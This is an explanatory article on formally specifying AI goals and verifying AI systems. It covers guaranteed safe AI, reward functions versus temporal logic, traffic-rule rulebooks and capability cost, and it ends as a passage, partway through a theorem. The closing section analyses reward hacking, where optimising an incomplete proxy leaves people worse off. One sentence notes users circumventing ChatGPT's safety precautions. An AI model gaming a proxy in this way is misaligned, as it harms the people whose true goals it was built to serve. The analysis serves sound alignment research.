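# Formal specification of AI goals and constraints, and the capability cost of verifiable AI systems

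## What a formal specification is and what verification promises

A formal specification is a statement of required or forbidden behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Because the meaning is exact, a computer can help check whether a system complies, and sometimes a proof can settle the question conclusively. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes writing such specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers, and cites collision avoidance in robotics and medical device software as areas where engineers already do it. This is harder for artificial intelligence (AI), because people often cannot state exactly what they want from a general-purpose system, and it is hard to prove anything about the neural networks inside it. The two main questions are therefore how much of what people want can be formally specified, and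 what a system loses when its builders have to make it checkable.

The implementation is the program, trained network or whole machine that runs. Verification means checking whether the implementation meets the specification, and validation means checking whether the specification captures what people want. A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but no proof would have revealed the omission, because a proof relates two precisely defined objects and what people want is not precisely defined.

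Formal verification requires a stricter kind of proof than most of mathematics does. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes informal proofs, which have to convince an intelligent and sceptical human, from formal proofs, which have enough detail for a computer to check. A formal proof is a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a simple program can check, however hard the proof was to find. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a program would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to understand that code and the specification, but they don't need to read the proof.

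Formal verification is worth the trouble because testing can't cover every case. Lamport was concerned with programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can interleave in too many orders for anyone to try them all. AI systems likewise have too many possible inputs to test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. A verifier is a procedure that shows, by proof or by a sound bound, that a system meets its specification. "Sound" means that the procedure never approves a system that violates the specification, which testing can't guarantee no matter how many tests the system passes.

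### A robot in a hospital

Consider a wheeled robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards and must not hurt anyone. One requirement for it is easy to write. Let d(t) be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person at time t, and v(t) the robot's speed in metres per second. Then:

for every time t: if d(t) < 2, then v(t) ≤ 0.5

The two numbers are arbitrary and somebody at the hospital would have to choose them, but after that there is nothing left to interpret. An accurate log of positions and speeds is enough to decide whether the robot kept the rule. (Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what holds always or eventually, has a shorter notation for the same thing.)

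"The robot does no harm" is harder to specify than the speed rule. Suppose a visitor trips over the robot while it is standing still, or an urgent dose arrives late because the robot slowed down in a crowded corridor, as the speed rule requires. To settle whether the robot did harm, a formal version would need definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to define in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They also call harm a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree in edge cases about whether anyone was harmed.

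In practice the hospital would probably settle for the speed limit and a handful of similar rules. Each would be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The speed limit is a decent proxy for not injuring people in collisions, but it does nothing to prevent a patient from being handed the wrong pills. The difference between what the hospital intended and what it wrote down is the specification gap, and even the best proof covers only what it wrote down.

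Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from Level 0 (none) to Level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). The speed limit belongs at Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly tractable to express. "Do no harm" would be at least Level 6, which covers comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise.

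### Safety and liveness, goals and constraints

Computer scientists sort specifications by the kind of proof they need. In Lamport's terms, a safety property is that something will not happen and a liveness property is that something must happen. Lamport later described the pair as generalising what Robert Floyd had proved in 1967 about single-process programs, namely that a program can stop only with a correct result and that it eventually stops.

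The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break, so it always holds. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b messages, and another takes them out. The condition to prove is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where n is the number of messages in the buffer, so that no message is ever added to a full buffer or removed from an empty one. The proof attaches an assertion to each point in each process, then shows that every step leads from a true assertion to a true one and that no step of one process makes an assertion about the other false. This avoids having to examine whole histories, of which there are infinitely many.

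The robot's speed limit alone is too weak to be an invariant. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and a person 2.1 metres away is walking towards it at the same speed. The robot is obeying the rule, but it can't brake quickly enough to avoid breaking it a moment later. If it can shed one metre per second each second, it needs a full second to slow to 0.5 metres per second, during which it covers 1 metre and the person covers 1.5. To reach that speed before the person is within 2 metres, it has to start braking when they are still 4.5 metres away. The proof has to show that each step preserves this stronger condition, which requires the robot to begin braking early enough for its current speed.

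For liveness, the prover instead looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of corridor segments left on the robot's route.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then:

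- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation of σᵢ lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in P.

A breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterwards, whereas a liveness property can still be satisfied however much time has passed. "Every ordered medicine eventually arrives" is a liveness property, and a very weak promise, since a robot that is a year late has not yet broken it. Ward staff want delivery within thirty minutes, which is a safety property by these definitions because a missed deadline is identifiable and no later delivery can undo it.

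"Safety" in this technical sense therefore has no special connection with danger. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues say they instead use the word to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is P̄, the smallest one that contains P. The liveness property is L, the set of all executions except those that are in P̄ but not in P. P is the intersection of P̄ and L by construction, and a short topological argument shows that L is a liveness property. For example, "the medicine box stays locked until a nurse signs, and a nurse does sign" splits into the safety property "the box never opens before a signature" and the liveness property "a signature eventually comes".

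A system can satisfy a specification that contains only prohibitions without doing anything useful. In *Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of a rule that no two processes may be in a critical section of their code at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters that section meets the rule. Likewise, a robot that never leaves its charging dock meets its speed limit.

Specifications can also be divided into goals, which are things the system should achieve, and constraints, which are things it must never do along the way. The thirty-minute deadline is a goal, though it has the logical form of a safety property. AI developers often express goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and train the system to maximise the total over time. Dalrymple and colleagues allow reward functions as specifications only if they are bounded, because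 it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. Once every medicine has arrived within thirty minutes, the robot has nothing more to gain. If its goal were to maximise deliveries with no upper limit, it could always gain by skipping another precaution.

### World model, specification and verifier

The speed limit refers to people, who are not part of the robot. Without some description of the robot's surroundings, one can prove only facts about its inputs and outputs, such as that a certain kind of camera image leads to a certain kind of command to the wheels. The hospital cares about what then happens in the corridor. The scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, therefore has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification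 sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues define "guaranteed safe" formally in an appendix. A policy π chooses the system's next action from its past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state. A specification φ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value φ(π, m) between 0 and 1. A verifier V computes or estimates that value, and may return a range. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls within some permissible set.

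For the hospital robot, the actions are commands to the motors, and the states record where the robot, the people and the doors are and how fast anything is moving. The observations are camera images and distance readings. Since nobody can predict where a particular visitor will walk, the world model can allow every path at up to, say, 1.5 metres per second, and the verifier must then cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in general this way. If the model allows a person to step out of any doorway, the robot must slow down before it reaches one.

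Let φ be the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that the robot gets through a shift without breaking the speed limit. The verifier might return a range of 0.99999 to 1 for φ, and the hospital might require the whole range to lie above 0.9999. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such thresholds to collective deliberation. They also want the verifier to reach at least Level 8 on their 0-to-10 scale. Standardised tests and automated red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) are at Levels 2 to 5. A sound bound on the probability of failure is Level 9, and a formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero.

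The result is a conditional guarantee that the robot will keep the rule at least this often if the hospital behaves as the model allows. People disagree about how good a model of a real hospital anyone could write. The specification can be just as unreliable. The paper's closest case to the hospital robot is a household robot, whose specification is a few lines of ordinary English, including "ensuring no harm comes to humans". This is the same hard requirement as before, and it still has not been formalised.

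The paper's self-driving car example is more developed. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority, plus a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains when the car leaves the scenarios its designers modelled. During the drive, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. The hospital robot could use all of this, with collision rules ranked above the delivery deadline and a backup that brakes and stands still.

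As of mid-2026, AI safety researchers treat specifying a system, designing it and verifying it as separate research tasks, each with its own unsolved problems. Methods that give quantitative guarantees are not yet common or practical for the most capable general-purpose models.

### What checkability costs

Capability cost is what a system loses in performance, generality, speed or development effort because it must be verifiable. It arises in four ways.

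The check may be conservative, meaning that it blocks some acceptable actions to ensure that no unacceptable one gets through. The braking rule above is an example, since the robot slows down for everyone 4.5 metres away, though most of them are not about to walk into it. Verification can also rule out entire designs. A single large network that turns camera images directly into wheel commands might drive better than anything else available, but if no verifier can check it, the hospital gets a simpler system. Running the check also takes time, since in this scheme the verifier must approve every output before it takes effect. Finally, somebody has to write the specification and the world model and produce the proofs. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described this burden as very high even for relatively simple properties of ordinary software, because the labour is so specialised, and they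 hoped that AI would take over much of it.

An older and broader term is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a web forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing power needed to align an AI system, plus any performance lost, compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance.

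*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into performance, development effort and the calendar time before a model is ready to deploy. Refused actions, excluded designs and slow running would all come under performance, and the other two taxes together cover what capability cost counts as development effort. The larger difference is that alignment tax applies to any method of making a system do what people want, including training on human feedback, which provides no proof. Capability cost includes only what is given up to make a system checkable, and a robot with a verified speed limit may still be badly aligned in every other respect.

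Either way, the size of the burden matters, because companies in a highly competitive market can accept little of it. EA Forum's *alignment tax* describes one response, which is to reduce the burden by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Dalrymple and colleagues hope, more specifically, that specifications and verification methods, once developed, will serve many systems at a much lower cost for each, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new system. They offer no measurements to support this forecast, and it applies mainly to development effort. Performance losses would remain. A hospital buying its thousandth robot may pay almost nothing for the proof, but the robot will still have to slow down when anyone is within four and a half metres.

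## Languages for stating goals and constraints

Anyone who wants a checkable system has to choose a language for its specification, and the choice limits which requirements they can state. AI developers mostly write goals as reward functions, because learning algorithms are good at maximising a number. Engineers who verify hardware and software mostly use temporal logic. Some ordinary requirements are easy to state in one of these languages and impossible to state in the other.

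### Reward

The usual setting for a reward function is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set S of states and a set A of actions
- the probabilities of starting in each state
- a transition function τ(s, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. If the hospital robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, its return is

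G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The value J(π) of a policy π is the expected return of a robot that follows it. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and γ is 0.99 per second. A delivery after 100 seconds then adds about 3.7 to the return, and one after 1,000 seconds adds almost nothing. Choosing γ therefore also means choosing how urgent the medicines are.

The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They start from somebody's preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. A Markov reward function that matches the preferences exists exactly when five axioms hold:

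1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, and vice versa.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
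5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t to the front of A and of B multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory. They are enough to give every history h a utility u(h). One could then reward the robot with the change in utility at each step, but that reward might depend on everything the robot had done so far. The fifth axiom removes this dependence because it implies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history h with t in front. The theorem also has a machine-checked proof.

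A reward function assumes completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this leaves no room for goals that people cannot compare. For example, a hospital may have no view on how much patient privacy is worth giving up for a faster delivery, but a reward function has to set an exchange rate between the two. Having no view differs from being indifferent, since a slightly faster delivery would break a tie but might leave the hospital just as undecided.

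### The two corridors

Suppose the robot passes through two corridors on every trip. Because of a door between them, it enters the second corridor from the same spot whatever it did in the first. The staff will accept either side, as long as the robot keeps to the same one in both corridors. The acceptable policies are left-left (LL) and right-right (RR), and the unacceptable ones are LR and RL.

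Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and y_L and y_R the discounted rewards in the second. Rewards elsewhere on the trip are the same for all four policies, so only these matter:

- LL scores x_L + y_L, and RR scores x_R + y_R
- LR scores x_L + y_R, and RL scores x_R + y_L

Each line adds up to x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R. If LL and RR both score V and nothing scores higher, the two mixed policies must also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, and all four policies are equally good. Even if LL and RR have different scores, they can't each beat both mixed policies, because the two pairs have the same sum.

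The proof adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, they prove that some tasks in some environments can't be expressed by any Markov reward function. Such tasks also appeared under nearly every setting they tried when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. The share of sets with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

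For a designer who knows the environment, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. If the designer is unsure which of several environments the robot will face, a task may have no single reward function that works in all of them, even if it has a suitable one for each.

Bowling and colleagues trace the corridor problem to their fifth axiom. The robot does better to stay on whichever side it has already kept to, so the preference between left and right reverses depending on its earlier choice. The axiom rules this out because multiplying the difference in value between two options by γ(t) can shrink that difference but never reverse it.

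One solution is to use more than one reward function. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several of them together can single out any set of deterministic policies. Two are enough for the corridors. Ignoring discounting, suppose the first function deducts a point for going left in the first corridor and a point for going right in the second, while the second function deducts a point for going right in the first and a point for going left in the second. LL and RR score −1 on both functions. LR scores −2 on the first and RL scores −2 on the second, so among the deterministic policies, requiring a total of at least −1 on each function excludes only LR and RL. But a robot that picked a side at random in each corridor would also meet both requirements, because they constrain only its average score, which would be −1 on each function.

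### Several goals, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a stricter test, which requires the reward function to rank all policies correctly because a learner rarely finds the best one in a complex environment. If a task only requires a particular deterministic policy to be optimal, some reward function can always express it. The paper's negative results therefore matter mainly for systems that are still suboptimal after training, which in practice is most of them.

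They prove that, with several objectives, a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking matches a weighted sum of their scores. A single reward function therefore cannot express strict priorities such as "avoid collisions first, be punctual second". Under any weighted sum, a large enough gain in punctuality makes up for a small enough rise in the probability of a collision, whereas a strict priority never allows that trade. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward function also cannot express the goal of maximising a policy's worst score, or of maximising one score subject to a minimum on another.

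Risk aversion is also hard to express with a reward function. A hospital might prefer a robot that makes 5 deliveries every shift to one that makes 11 on half its shifts and none on the rest, although the second has the higher average. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra delivery counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward function can apply such a function to the return. This is because, if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way have returns that differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

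The third and least familiar kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what an agent could do. For example, "The robot must always be able to get back to its dock" doesn't require the robot to go back. In a known building, a designer could list every state from which the robot can't reach the dock and penalize each one. A different building would need a different list, and no single reward function gives the right ranking in all buildings.

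None of this makes the tasks unlearnable, since researchers have built specialised algorithms for many of them. A common one drops the idea of a single number and uses a constrained Markov decision process, which has a separate cost function C beside the reward R:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ c

For the robot, J_R could be the expected number of deliveries and J_C the expected number of times it breaks the speed limit near people. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence and continuity. Here is a hospital version of their argument. Let the limit be one breach a month on average, and consider three plans:

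- A makes 20 deliveries a day with one breach a month
- B makes 30 deliveries a day with two breaches a month
- C makes 10 deliveries a day with none

A is preferred to B because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each month decides between A and C, or between B and C. Both lotteries stay within the limit, but the one with B averages 20 deliveries a day and the one with A averages 15, so the preference flips. One can fault either the axiom or the constraint for this. A limit on an average permits a reckless month if a cautious one offsets it, and a hospital may well not want that.

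### Temporal logic

A temporal formula applies to each run of the system separately, so there is no average to exploit. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "near" (a person is within two metres) and "slow" (the robot is moving at no more than half a metre per second). It combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators:

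- X, "next". G(bumped → X stopped): whenever the robot bumps into something, it is stationary one step later.
- G, "always". G(near → slow): the speed limit.
- F, "eventually". F delivered: the medicine arrives at some point.
- U, "until". locked U signed: the box stays locked until a nurse signs, and a nurse does sign.

The operators nest. GF docked means that the robot returns to its dock again and again without end, and FG docked means that from some point on it never leaves. The corridor task, which defeated every Markov reward function, takes one line:

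(F left₁ ∧ F left₂) ∨ (F right₁ ∧ F right₂)

LTL also has limits. As Skalse and Abate note, it describes only what happens in a run, so it cannot express "able to get back to the dock". Computation tree logic, a related logic that quantifies over possible futures, can express this as AG EF docked, which means that from every state the robot might reach, some continuation leads to the dock.

LTL also has no explicit measure of time. For this reason, *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to formalise traffic rules, chooses metric temporal logic instead, where operators carry time intervals. The thirty-minute deadline becomes G(ordered → F[0,30] delivered), with time in minutes.

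Signal temporal logic applies timed operators to measured quantities such as the distance d(t) and the speed v(t). Besides a verdict, it gives each formula a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the formula holds with room to spare and negative if it fails. The score of d ≥ 2 is d − 2. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. The speed limit amounts to G(d ≥ 2 ∨ v ≤ 0.5), so its score is

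ρ = min over t of max(d(t) − 2, 0.5 − v(t))

If at the worst moment a person is 1.5 metres away and the robot is moving at 0.7 metres per second, the score is max(−0.5, −0.2) = −0.2, meaning the robot was 0.2 metres per second too fast. Because the formula compares metres with metres per second, somebody has to choose how to scale the two quantities, and that choice can change which of two breaches looks worse.

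*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, lists this ability to measure degrees of compliance as an advantage of temporal logics. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can still score well while heading toward a violation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that complies with every rule while overtaking a long truck, until it nears a no-overtaking sign and has no room to get back into its lane. The hospital robot had the same problem when it obeyed its speed limit but was too close to a person to brake in time.

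Probabilistic temporal logic adds a bound on how likely a formula is to hold. For an eight-hour shift of 28,800 one-second steps, the hospital could require

P≥0.9999 [G≤28800 (near → slow)]

which means that with probability at least 0.9999 the robot keeps the speed limit for the whole shift.

### Turning formulas into rewards

Since the best-developed learning algorithms maximise reward, it is tempting to write the goal in logic and convert it. Reward machines go some of the way. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a finite set of memory states, an initial memory state u₀, a rule δ_u for updating the memory, and a rule δ_r that makes the reward depend on it. For the corridors:

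- δ_u(u₀, left₁) = u_L and δ_u(u₀, right₁) = u_R
- the reward is 1 for left₂ in memory state u_L and for right₂ in u_R, and 0 otherwise

LL and RR now earn a reward and the mixed policies earn nothing. This is consistent with the corridor proof, which assumed that the robot's state didn't record which side it had chosen. Treating the original state and the memory state as a single state makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary algorithms apply.

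Memory isn't enough for goals without a deadline. Suppose the robot only has to deliver eventually. It can take a lift that gets it there at once with probability 0.99 and otherwise traps it for good, or it can wait at a fire door that opens with probability 0.001 each second, so it eventually gets through with probability 1. The door is the better choice under the formula F delivered, but with a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.99, the lift is worth 0.99 and the door about 0.09.

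Moving γ closer to 1 repairs this example, but the fix fails if the door opens rarely enough, so the designer would have to know the probabilities before choosing γ. Alur and colleagues prove that for both "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe", there are environments where no discounted reward, even one that depends on the entire past, leads to the right policy under all transition probabilities. Rewarding the long-run average instead of a discounted sum works for both goals, though no single reward machine of that kind handles "again and again" (GF) in every environment.

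A hospital would take the lift. It is strange to want something to happen "eventually" with no time limit, and part of the mismatch comes from the formula, which ignores delay.

Learning such goals directly, without converting them, runs into a related obstacle. The usual standard is that after some number N of trials, the learner should have a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on the size of the environment but not on its transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable to this standard if and only if its truth or falsity can always be determined within some fixed number of steps.

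To see why, put the robot in front of two unmarked buttons. One opens the way to the ward and the other locks the robot in a storeroom for ever, but each press works only with probability p. Until a press works, the robot has no evidence about which button is which and can only guess. Yang and colleagues derive the bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the robot needs about 1,600 presses, and with p at one in a million it needs about 1.6 million. Because the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough. In tests of existing algorithms, the number of samples needed also rose steeply as p fell.

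"Always" fails the standard because tiny risks add up over time. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a breach each second is certain to commit one eventually, so its probability of satisfying G(near → slow) is 0. A policy with no such risk satisfies it with probability 1, but a learner could watch both for days without noticing a difference. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm meets the standard for safety goals in general.

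Setting a time limit fixes most of this. Over one eight-hour shift, the one-in-a-million risk is about 2.8 per cent, so a small error in estimating the risk changes the score only slightly. Yang and colleagues show that every formula with a fixed horizon can be learned with guarantees, by adding memory that tracks the formula's progress and then rewarding success. "Deliver within thirty minutes" has a fixed horizon. "Deliver every order within thirty minutes" has one only if it covers a set period, such as a single shift, rather than running for ever, and the guarantee then ends with the shift. Another option is to supply a known lower limit on the transition probabilities, which caps how long the robot can wait at the buttons without learning anything.

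These theorems are about learning in an unknown environment. When the transition probabilities are known, established algorithms can compute a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying a temporal formula. Unbounded goals are therefore less of an obstacle when the verifier is given a world model, provided the model's probabilities are right. For "always" over unlimited time, they have to be exactly right, because even a one-in-a-million chance of violation at every step makes eventual violation certain.

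### A German motorway rule

Traffic law is a good test of these languages because the rules already exist and people have argued about their meaning in court. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates a set of German motorway rules into metric temporal logic. It draws on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. It also includes a version in precise ordinary language, between the legal text and the formula, so that lawyers could check it.

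One of the rules forbids a car to drive faster than the traffic to its left. It has three exceptions. The car may go slightly faster if the vehicle on its left is in congestion, slow-moving traffic or a queue. It may also go faster if a broad lane marking separates the two, or if it is on an access ramp and the traffic on the main carriageway is flowing freely. Writing "ego" for the autonomous car, o for the other vehicle and dense(o) for any of the three kinds of heavy traffic, the formula is roughly

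G( left_of(o, ego) ∧ faster(ego, o) → (dense(o) ∧ slightly_faster(ego, o)) ∨ broad_marking_between(ego, o) ∨ (on_ramp(ego) ∧ on_carriageway(o) ∧ ¬dense(o)) )

The only temporal operator is G. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the predicates, several of which needed numbers:

| Words in the rule | Meaning in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| slightly higher speed | less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
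| congestion | at least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at no more than 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) |
| slow-moving traffic | the same, at no more than 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) |
| queue of vehicles | the same, at no more than 16.67 m/s (60 km/h) |

Maierhofer and colleagues list these values as user-defined parameters, so another team could choose differently. Under their values, a car may legally pass a queue at 19 km/h above the queue's speed but not at 21 km/h. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which formalises German traffic rules in plain LTL, distinguishes two tasks. Codification gives a rule its logical structure, and concretisation gives its predicates an exact meaning. A logician can do the first, but the second involves decisions closer to legislation, such as setting "slightly" at 20 km/h.

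Maierhofer and colleagues argue that the law is vague so that courts can decide cases with incomplete evidence, but that a car which records its surroundings can apply exact rules. They checked the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on motorways. Over 99 per cent obeyed the rule about traffic on the left, but only 78 per cent obeyed the speed limits and 63 per cent kept the required safe distance. About 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. It is unclear from the recordings whether drivers often break the law or whether some of the chosen numbers are stricter than the law as courts apply it.

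*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by the same group (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff), covers the rules for intersections with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither.

### Rulebooks for conflicting rules

A specification that is a conjunction of traffic rules can't rank a car's options when the car can't obey all the rules. If the only way to avoid a collision is to cross a solid line, every option violates the specification, and a true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a method for such cases, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy.

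In a rulebook, each rule r assigns to every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0 that measures how badly x violates it. The score for a speed limit might be the length of time spent above it, and the score for harming people might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that cannot avoid hitting someone then at least has a reason to brake. The rules also have an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

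for every rule r on which x does worse than y, there is a higher-priority rule r′ on which x does better

Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The car can (a) stop behind the obstacle, (b) squeeze past within the lane, (c) cross the lane boundary on a short path, or (d) cross it on a longer path. Their rulebook gives top priority to not getting stuck and lowest priority to keeping the path short. Staying in lane and keeping clear of obstacles come in between, and neither ranks above the other. Every other option therefore beats (a), and (c) beats (d). But (b) breaks the clearance rule and (c) breaks the lane rule, so the rulebook leaves them incomparable. Ranking lane-keeping above clearance would make (b) the best option, and the reverse ranking would make (c) the best.

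Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as a strength, because an international rulebook could fix the priorities everyone shares and each country could then add its own. They prove that adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference set by the original rulebook. They think that, ideally, national regulations based on public discussion would set the main priorities and developers would fill in the rest.

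Rulebooks can express preferences that a reward function cannot, because unranked rules violate completeness and a strict chain of priorities violates continuity. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that rulebooks also cover two familiar schemes, since rules of equal rank correspond to a weighted sum and a strict chain gives a lexicographic order. A lexicographic order compares outcomes on the top rule and uses lower rules only to break ties.

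Under strict priority, though, any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the hospital robot's top rule were to minimise the probability of a collision, the robot would never leave its dock. To avoid this, the designer has to treat small risks as zero, which again requires choosing a number.

Censi and colleagues compare definite outcomes, but a real planner has only their probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the comparison to uncertain outcomes.

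Other recent work questions whether one fixed order of rules can suit every situation. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports interviews in which experts treated safety as non-negotiable but gave legal compliance more or less weight depending on the circumstances, and it takes this as evidence against fixed hierarchies. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, lets the order vary with the context. It sorts rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, because re-ranking every pair of rules for each context would be highly inefficient. For an ambulance on duty, progress can then rank above road compliance, so the ambulance may briefly drive against the traffic. This also requires a definition of "on duty" that the vehicle can evaluate.

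## What happens when a stated goal leaves something out

A hospital can choose the right language for its robot's goal and still leave out something it cares about. How much the omission matters depends largely on how hard the robot pursues the stated goal.

### Goodhart's law

People pick a proxy because it has tracked what they want in the cases they have seen. Goodhart's law is that this relationship tends to break down once people use the proxy as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation in 1975 about British monetary policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and call it an informal principle. It doesn't specify when the breakdown happens or how bad it gets.

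*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a precise version. Take a reference policy π₀, such as the way the hospital runs its deliveries now. A reward function is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that π₀ produces. Let π̃ be the policy that maximises the proxy, and J the true value of a policy. Reward hacking occurs if

J(π̃) < J(π₀)

so that optimising the proxy leaves the hospital worse off than if it had changed nothing.

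### The incomplete-proxy theorem

Suppose the robot works ten hours a day, spending *a* hours on medicines and *b* hours on clean linen. The hospital's true utility is *U* = ln *a* + ln *b*, so the first hour on either task is worth far more than the ninth. The written goal covers only medicines, so the proxy utility is *a*.

| Medicines (a) | Linen (b) | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
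| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts at a = 1, the proxy and the true utility rise together until a = 5. Anyone who checked before then would conclude that the proxy was working. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, and each further tenfold cut in linen lowers utility by another 2.3, with no lower limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens in general under the following assumptions:

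1. The world has L attributes, and true utility is continuous and increases with each of them.
2. The attributes compete for resources. A continuous constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and more of any attribute uses up some of the slack.
3. The proxy is continuous, increases with each attribute it covers, covers fewer than L of them, and never changes.
4. The robot pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or towards it for ever.
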